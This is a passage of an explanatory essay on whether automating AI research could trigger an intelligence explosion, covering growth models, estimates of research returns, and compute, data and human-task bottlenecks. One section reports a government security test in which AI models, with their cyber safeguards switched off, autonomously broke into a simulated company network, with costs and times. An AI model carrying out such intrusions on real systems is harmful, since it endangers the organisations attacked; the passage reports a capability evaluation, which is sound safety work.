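These figures describe abilities that some model already has. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks, which test the newest abilities, has required more expensive models. Falling prices are therefore more likely to make human-level machines plentiful than to make the first superhuman machine cheap.

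### The price of a break-in

A recent security test shows how differently money works on a model that can do a job and on one that can't. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had OpenAI's models try to break into it without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

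| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. Another $168 would probably have paid for a second break-in with GPT-6.2 Astra, but another failure with GPT-5.6 Sol. The better model was therefore also cheaper to use, which is more than Good's argument requires. However, the $168 covers only running the model, not what OpenAI spent on training and research to get from Sol to Astra.

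The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on a real company could cost much more, or fail.

### Whether numbers add up to quality

Doubling compute reliably gives more copies, more speed or more attempts. Critics of the large workforce estimates doubt that this greater quantity amounts to the kind of ability Good had in mind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this distinction in a mathematical model of AI research. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of all tasks that AI can do. In the model, more compute increases output on the tasks AI can already do but doesn't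 increase their share.

*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, in which research is like picking apples. An AI agent is like a robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height, perhaps including some that people missed. More robots of the same height would pick those apples sooner, but only a taller robot could reach the rest, so the returns to using more agents fall sharply. The Metaculus forecasting contest is a small real example, where adding more bots made the team perform worse.

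Current agents also need people to direct them. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Until agents can plan and check their own work, a company that doubled its number of agents might not have enough people to supervise them.

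### Work that must happen in order

Some research would be hard to divide even among excellent researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by contrasting making goods with finding ideas. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many goods, but if it doubles its research staff, it may get the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

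Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They must find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, usually several times over, and each round depends on the last. In AI research, too, many steps in an experiment or training run have to wait for earlier ones. More compute lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

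A developer also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible setting at once. Trammell considers a network of ten trillion numbers, each either 0 or 1. It has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all.

Economists often account for duplicated effort by assuming that the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make research only ten times as fast. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues use average 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed. But compute grew rapidly over the same period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware. Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have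 checked such formulas against growth of a few per cent a year, not against a workforce that suddenly becomes thousands of times larger.

Trammell objects to the formula itself because, whatever the value of λ, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He proposes that the number who can usefully work together at any moment has a ceiling, which depends on the tools for dividing and combining their work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of artificial researchers, the usual forecasts don't change. If it rises more slowly than that number but faster than technology in general, an intelligence explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

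AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the existing copies know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, perhaps in one large jump. People are already learning to use many agents together. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest one per cent of daily users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using agents in parallel.

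Copies that know the same things tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Members of an AI team currently think much more alike than members of a human team, but he thinks developers will eventually be able to train them to think less alike than human teammates do.

The value of running many copies depends on how easily a good idea can be recognised. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of finding the step that solves a problem, and a test can pick out the one that succeeds. With 5,000 independent copies, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one finds it. If all the copies share the same blind spot, the extra 4,999 add nothing. Running many copies is therefore most useful for work such as programming, where tests are quick, and least useful where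 judging an idea is as hard as coming up with it.

Chan and colleagues accept that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In that case, the twenty million would be less impressive, but a better model would be more valuable than they assume. They treat an improvement in ability as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but even a small improvement in the model could in that case be worth more than doubling the number of copies.

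No one has measured how large a group of AI agents can get before its members mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. The results would also show how much that limit could rise with better coordination tools.

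## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A company with millions of artificial researchers would probably make faster progress than one with a few thousand human researchers, but its progress could still slow down. Researchers of any kind tend to find the easy improvements first, and those that remain take more work. Good's argument therefore depends on its fourth claim, that each gain in ability more than makes up for the added difficulty of the next improvement.

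### Returns on reinvested thinking

An AI system can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and each of these lets it do more thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether they are large enough to keep the process going.

He illustrated the question with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Fermi's reactor had an average of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately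 had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

Fermi had calculated the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction in advance, but nobody can yet calculate such a threshold for AI. Yudkowsky, who did not claim that minds behave like uranium, therefore sketched three possible outcomes.

In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvesting them is pointless. If returns grow only as the base-10 logarithm of the effort invested, a thousand units of effort produce three more. Reinvesting those three raises the return from 3 to about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.

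He called the middle case "intelligence combustion" and attributed the view behind it to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject in 2008, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, growth comes from many contributors who build on one another's discoveries. Clever people have long invented things and reinvested the proceeds, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, without exploding. No single AI system would supply more than a tiny fraction of total progress. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, as it became cheaper and took over more of the work. The result could still be dramatic, since Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

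Yudkowsky argued that an "intelligence explosion" could happen because an AI system could use its intelligence to improve the machinery it thinks with, which people have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but did not make their neurons faster. He also pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence had not become drastically harder to produce. He admitted that this comparison was "incredibly oversimplified".

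A single AI model can run as millions of copies, so one company's system could also be a large population of contributors. Present AI therefore doesn't fit neatly as either one mind or many, and that distinction matters less than how much progress each increase in research labour produces.

### The growth model

Most attempts to answer that use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves:

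dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) again measures how much adding researchers helps. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0, a research team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage gain halves every time the software doubles in quality.

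With human researchers, E grows only when companies hire. Full automation links it to A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same hardware supports twice as many artificial researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which varies as A^(λ−β). Each time the software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

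r = λ/β

Above 1, progress speeds up. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady exponential rate, and below 1 it slows down.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a toy example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes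 only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, even though ideas are still getting harder to find. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months.

An explosion therefore requires the work for each doubling to grow less than twofold, because the workforce doubles each time. Later improvements don't have to be easier in themselves.

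### Evidence from chips and software

Ideas have become harder to find in most fields that economists have measured. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented the pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The philosopher David Thorstad cites their result for computer chips in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also notes that drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.

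These figures show that β is above zero, but they don't show that r is below 1. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that chip makers needed about eighteen times the research effort to keep up the pace, or just over four doublings. Over the same forty-three years, the number of transistors doubled about twenty-one times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson report similar values of r, about 7 for computer hardware overall and 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, though they think both may be too high because manufacturers also gained from practice and larger factories. Chip progress did not explode, because having more transistors did not increase the number of chip designers.

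The same method works for software. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied a statistical version of this method to three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured quality by how little computing or data a program needs to reach a given performance. All three central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table shows two of them alongside older estimates that Eth and Davidson collected.

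| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles) | 3.5 | – |

The ranges for vision and language models are 90 per cent intervals. The third field, reinforcement learning, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, and the one for language models only just excludes them. The figures for chess, linear programming and logic puzzles come from older software that mostly doesn't use neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about present AI.

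Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. Their range is higher than most of the measured values because the measurements leave out some kinds of progress, such as improvements that developers make after the main training run. They think that including these could double the figure or more. This adjustment is a judgement, and it is the reason nearly all of their range lies above the threshold for explosive progress.

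### From today's pace to ten times faster

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They calculate that, with these values, each doubling of software quality after full automation would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

For progress to become ten times as fast, the software must double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, close to the recent pace of software progress, and add up the series:

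4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks, and the software would be 512 times as good as at the start.

The result depends heavily on r. The next table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
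|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| 1 | 100% | 40 months | unchanged |
| 0.83 | 113% | 68 months | about a third |
| 0.7 | 123% | 9 years | about a seventh |

The interval for reinforcement learning contains all four values, the interval for computer vision contains all but 0.7, and the interval for language models contains only 1.39. The evidence is therefore consistent with either a transformation in a year and a half or a slowdown lasting most of a decade.

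Even a correct value of r would not be enough to predict the timing, which depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, but they hope the data can determine the ratio even if it can't determine each exponent. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5.

Progress could also start much faster than Chan and colleagues assume. They begin from the present rate, but millions of artificial researchers would probably speed up progress before any feedback began. Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling takes one month. If r is 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. So even if r is below 1, which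 rules out sustained acceleration, progress could be very rapid at first and people might have little time.

If r stays above 1, the equation gives the absurd result of infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about nineteen months in Chan and colleagues' example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He thinks the model only needs to fit part of the path, just as an exponential curve can describe a population's early growth even if the population later levels off.

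### Why the estimates of r may be wrong

The estimates of r, like those of λ, may attribute progress to researchers when it came from growing compute, which let them run more and larger experiments. Some software improvements also help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which brings only small gains unless developers train with a lot of compute.

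Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that shows how much this matters. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language models needed about a third as much training compute each year for the same performance. Taking natural logarithms turns these into growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. If staff are the only research input, r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill reckon that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives

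r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same company's figures thus give a result above or below the threshold, depending on whether compute counts as an input.

Holding compute fixed makes the condition stricter. In the simplest model that combines labour and compute, artificial researchers would expand only labour, which is a third of the input, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. This correction is uncertain because nobody has established how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

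Measures of labour are poor too. For their main estimates, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers, while the older Epoch AI study of computer vision that Eth and Davidson cite counted the people who wrote them. Neither count includes engineers who publish nothing, and both miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which researchers had developed for computer vision. If the missing contributors increased more slowly than those counted, effort grew more slowly than measured and r should be higher. If they increased faster, r should be lower.

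Estimates of software progress vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all stages of development together. If research effort grows at the same rate in both cases, a tenfold gain implies an r more than five times as high as a 1.5-fold gain.

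Efficiency is also different from intelligence. The step E = kA is straightforward when better software means more copies of the same researcher, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and leaves a true intelligence explosion unmodelled. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But most estimates of r use the efficiency of training, which lets a developer build a more capable model with the same hardware, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that gain in capability is worth. Ho and Whitfill point out that r could be higher than estimated, if a small gain in intelligence is worth a great many researchers, or lower, if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency.

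In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets enough mediocre researchers replace a brilliant one. His model splits the condition in two. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can do, and it must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on one measurement, the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run for a given task. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

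### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that Good and later writers expect after that. The hypothesis he attacks requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed.

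His warning is a reason to doubt simple extrapolation. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts an intelligence explosion if current trends continue. It multiplies 5-fold yearly growth in training compute by 3-fold gains from better training methods and another 3-fold from later enhancements, for a total of 45-fold a year. Those trends depend on rising budgets and growing staffs, so they don't show that machines could sustain the growth by themselves.

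The warning applies less to Chan and colleagues, who make a smaller claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Their tenfold speed-up requires r to stay above 1 while software improves 512-fold, which is less than three orders of magnitude. It doesn't require machines to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice.

Thorstad next argues that artificial researchers can't escape diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement. The growth model already includes this effect as β. But the workforce also compounds over those rounds, and diminishing returns outweigh its growth only if they compound faster. The estimates of r compare the two rates for AI software, though the evidence is weak, and Thorstad gives no estimate of his own.

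He also expects obstacles outside the growth equation. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Hardware and algorithms must also eventually reach physical limits. Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall towards zero near those limits, but see no reason for the limits to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, whereas developers were already training models with nearly 10^26 by early 2025. If the estimate is right, learning is possible with at least a hundred times less computation than those models used.

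Thorstad's most distinctive objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

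The answer depends partly on the scale used to measure improvement. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Eth and Davidson avoid choosing a scale by measuring software by its effect on research. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, so chess ratings can't settle whether r exceeds 1. But nobody has measured how much research a more capable model adds, which their definition requires, and Thorstad's examples are a reason not to assume that the amount is large.

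Thorstad's case against the older philosophical arguments is stronger. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at design.

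Bostrom argued that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the problem's "recalcitrance", and that recalcitrance might stay low, partly because developers could feed a system far more knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that this would help, but sees no reason it should produce a superintelligence, since humanity already has the library. His objection leaves Good's claim without a general proof, so the claim has to be supported by measurements.

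### Before full automation

The condition r > 1 applies only when machines do all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling the quality of the software less than doubles the total research effort, so r must be higher for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If doubling the quality raised research effort by only 30 per cent, for example, r would have to be above about 2.6.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to present systems by asking how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if each point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

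On that estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the return has been rising. They also found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, although that spending is part of the research effort in any estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than wait for better records. For example, they propose giving researchers compute budgets of random sizes and measuring how much the size affects what they discover.

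## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

A value of r above 1 would not guarantee an explosion, because researchers with good ideas still need chips for experiments, data for training, people for the work that AI can't yet do, and time for each round of improvement. A shortage of any one of these could hold back even millions of artificial researchers.

### Compute for experiments

As software improves, the same chips can run more artificial researchers, but the compute available for experiments may not grow with them. If it doesn't, how much the extra researchers help depends on how far careful thought can replace testing. They might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or they might all be waiting to run experiments on the same machines.

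Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it's below 1. The table uses a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally to show how total research effort changes as the number of researchers grows and the compute for experiments stays fixed.

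| Researchers, compared with the start | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | just under 2 |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double research effort. The limit is much higher if labour and compute are weaker complements. A graph in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a σ of about 0.83. With equal weights, unlimited labour could then raise research effort 32-fold. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's worth would take about eleven days, until new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed.

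Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the same formula into the growth model to find what a software-only explosion would require. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed team of human researchers cause an explosion without AI.

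One study estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other, from what AI companies bought as prices changed. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became far cheaper relative to staff, the companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their costs rose, which is what happens when inputs are substitutes. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58.

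The answer reverses if we assume that researchers can trust an idea only after it has worked at nearly the scale of the company's largest model. They are then limited by the number of near-frontier experiments they can afford, which is the company's research compute divided by the compute in its largest training run. Models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can't replace an input that is getting more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

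We can't tell from the data which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, which would indicate complements, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

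How much a shortage of compute would slow the feedback loop depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is just as informative, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-scale experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research, but the bottleneck remains unless AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Scaling laws already let researchers predict a model's loss from much smaller models, but small experiments could miss ideas like the transformer, whose gains are small at low compute.

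More efficient algorithms ease a shortage of compute for experiments less than they seem to, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion. A developer that uses the savings to train more capable models can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could use some of the savings for experiments instead, but its models would then improve more slowly.

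Developers can also buy more chips, though slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion at the time, was growing 2.2-fold a year. Continued growth at that pace would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

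AI could speed up the supply of chips by designing better ones or helping to build more factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that improvements in software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65 per cent for chip technology alone and about 80 per cent for chip production alone. These figures are judgements. If they are roughly right, chip production is the loop most likely to keep accelerating but also one of the slowest to start.

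### Data

Developers have trained language models mainly on text from the internet, and people don't write fast enough to keep up with the demand for training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. According to *AI Forecasting*, Epoch AI researchers estimate the stock of good public text at about 300 trillion tokens, twenty times what a 15-trillion-token training run uses. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, using the whole stock would take 400 times the compute of that run. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach that level in less than four years.

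This limit applies to one training method, not to learning in general. People become competent adults after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, so a better method could need much less text. Nobody knows how hard it would be to find one.

Models can partly get around a shortage of human-written text by learning from checked results, as they already do in mathematics and programming. People may also be unable to write useful examples for a machine that is better than they are. Learning from checked results avoids this problem, which more text would not solve.

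How much a model can learn this way varies widely between fields. Suppose a test of new code takes ten minutes and a test of a drug on living cells takes two weeks. A system that needs each result before choosing its next attempt would get 144 results a day from the code but only 26 a year from the cells. A laboratory could test many drugs at once, but it would have to pay for each test, and living cells give noisier results than software. Chan and colleagues therefore expect AI to depend more on slow feedback from the real world in fields such as biology.

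AI research is like programming in that an AI agent can test its changes, for example by running a new training procedure on a small model and measuring the result. A shortage of human text is therefore more likely to make the resulting AI systems uneven in ability than to stop the feedback loop. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, in fields where there is no clean way to score output automatically. Some parts of AI research also lack such a way, including choosing which new ideas to pursue.

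### Tasks that still need people

Thorstad's tenfold limit applies to any process in which a tenth of the work can't speed up. In AI research, that tenth might be people deciding what to try and judging the results.

Automating more of the remaining work raises the limit on how much AI can speed up progress. If humans still do a tenth of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is tenfold. If AI then takes over nine-tenths of what is left, the limit rises to a hundredfold. How quickly AI takes over new tasks therefore matters as much as how quickly it does the tasks it already has.

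*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how such effects interact across the whole economy. In one feedback loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

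*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which software research is fully automated along with 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. The model economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. If AI instead takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, automating only 13 per cent is enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in hardware research matter most, since automating one contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

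These low thresholds depend on the model's assumption that the elasticity between human and AI tasks is exactly 1, as in the middle column of the table above. Under this assumption, if AI did tasks with a weight of 13 per cent, every tenfold increase in AI labour would raise output by about 35 per cent, however much AI labour there already was. If human tasks were bottlenecks, each tenfold increase would add less than the one before, and growth would trail off.

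The assumption also affects how complete the automation of software research has to be. With an elasticity of 1, it would matter little if people still did 1 per cent of the work. But if no other work can replace that 1 per cent and people can't do it any faster, software research can never go more than a hundred times as fast as before.

Davidson and colleagues call the six-year result a rough, illustrative calculation that leaves out these bottlenecks, which they think are important in reality. They also show that explosive growth remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. The simulation shows that explosive growth doesn't require robots to do most of the world's work, but the date is much less certain. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which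 research tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste, the ability to choose what is worth trying, among the things economists still have to add to their models.

### The length of each round

A new AI system takes time to build, however capable the researchers are. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. The usual growth equation omits this delay, because in it every improvement is immediately available for further research.

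Ord discusses a toy example from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose artificial researchers took over the work of making them faster, and the researchers ran on those computers. After the first doubling, they would think twice as fast and finish the next one in a year. The one after that would take six months, then three, and so on:

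2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of making better chips, but it shows that infinitely many shrinking intervals can add up to a finite time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if the machines don't double in speed each time. Suppose the first round takes two years, and the speed of each generation is proportional to the square of its number. The rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to about three years and three months. If speed is only proportional to the generation number, the rounds take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit.

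Ord turned this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in ability from each. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Ability passes every level by a certain date if and only if the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the total gain is finite, ability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. Tiny gains are therefore enough if they have no finite total and the rounds get shorter fast enough, but bigger gains can't make up for rounds that get shorter too slowly.

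Generation times can't really approach zero, so Ord does not expect this kind of growth to continue for long. But progress can be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time. Suppose ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current level. After five rounds it has gone through

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

Each round multiplies ability by a larger factor (2, 3, 7, 43 and then 1,807), so growth is faster than exponential. Ability is still finite at every date because there is a wait between rounds. If the same improvement happened continuously, without that wait, ability would become infinite in the time the stepwise process takes to get from 1 to 2.

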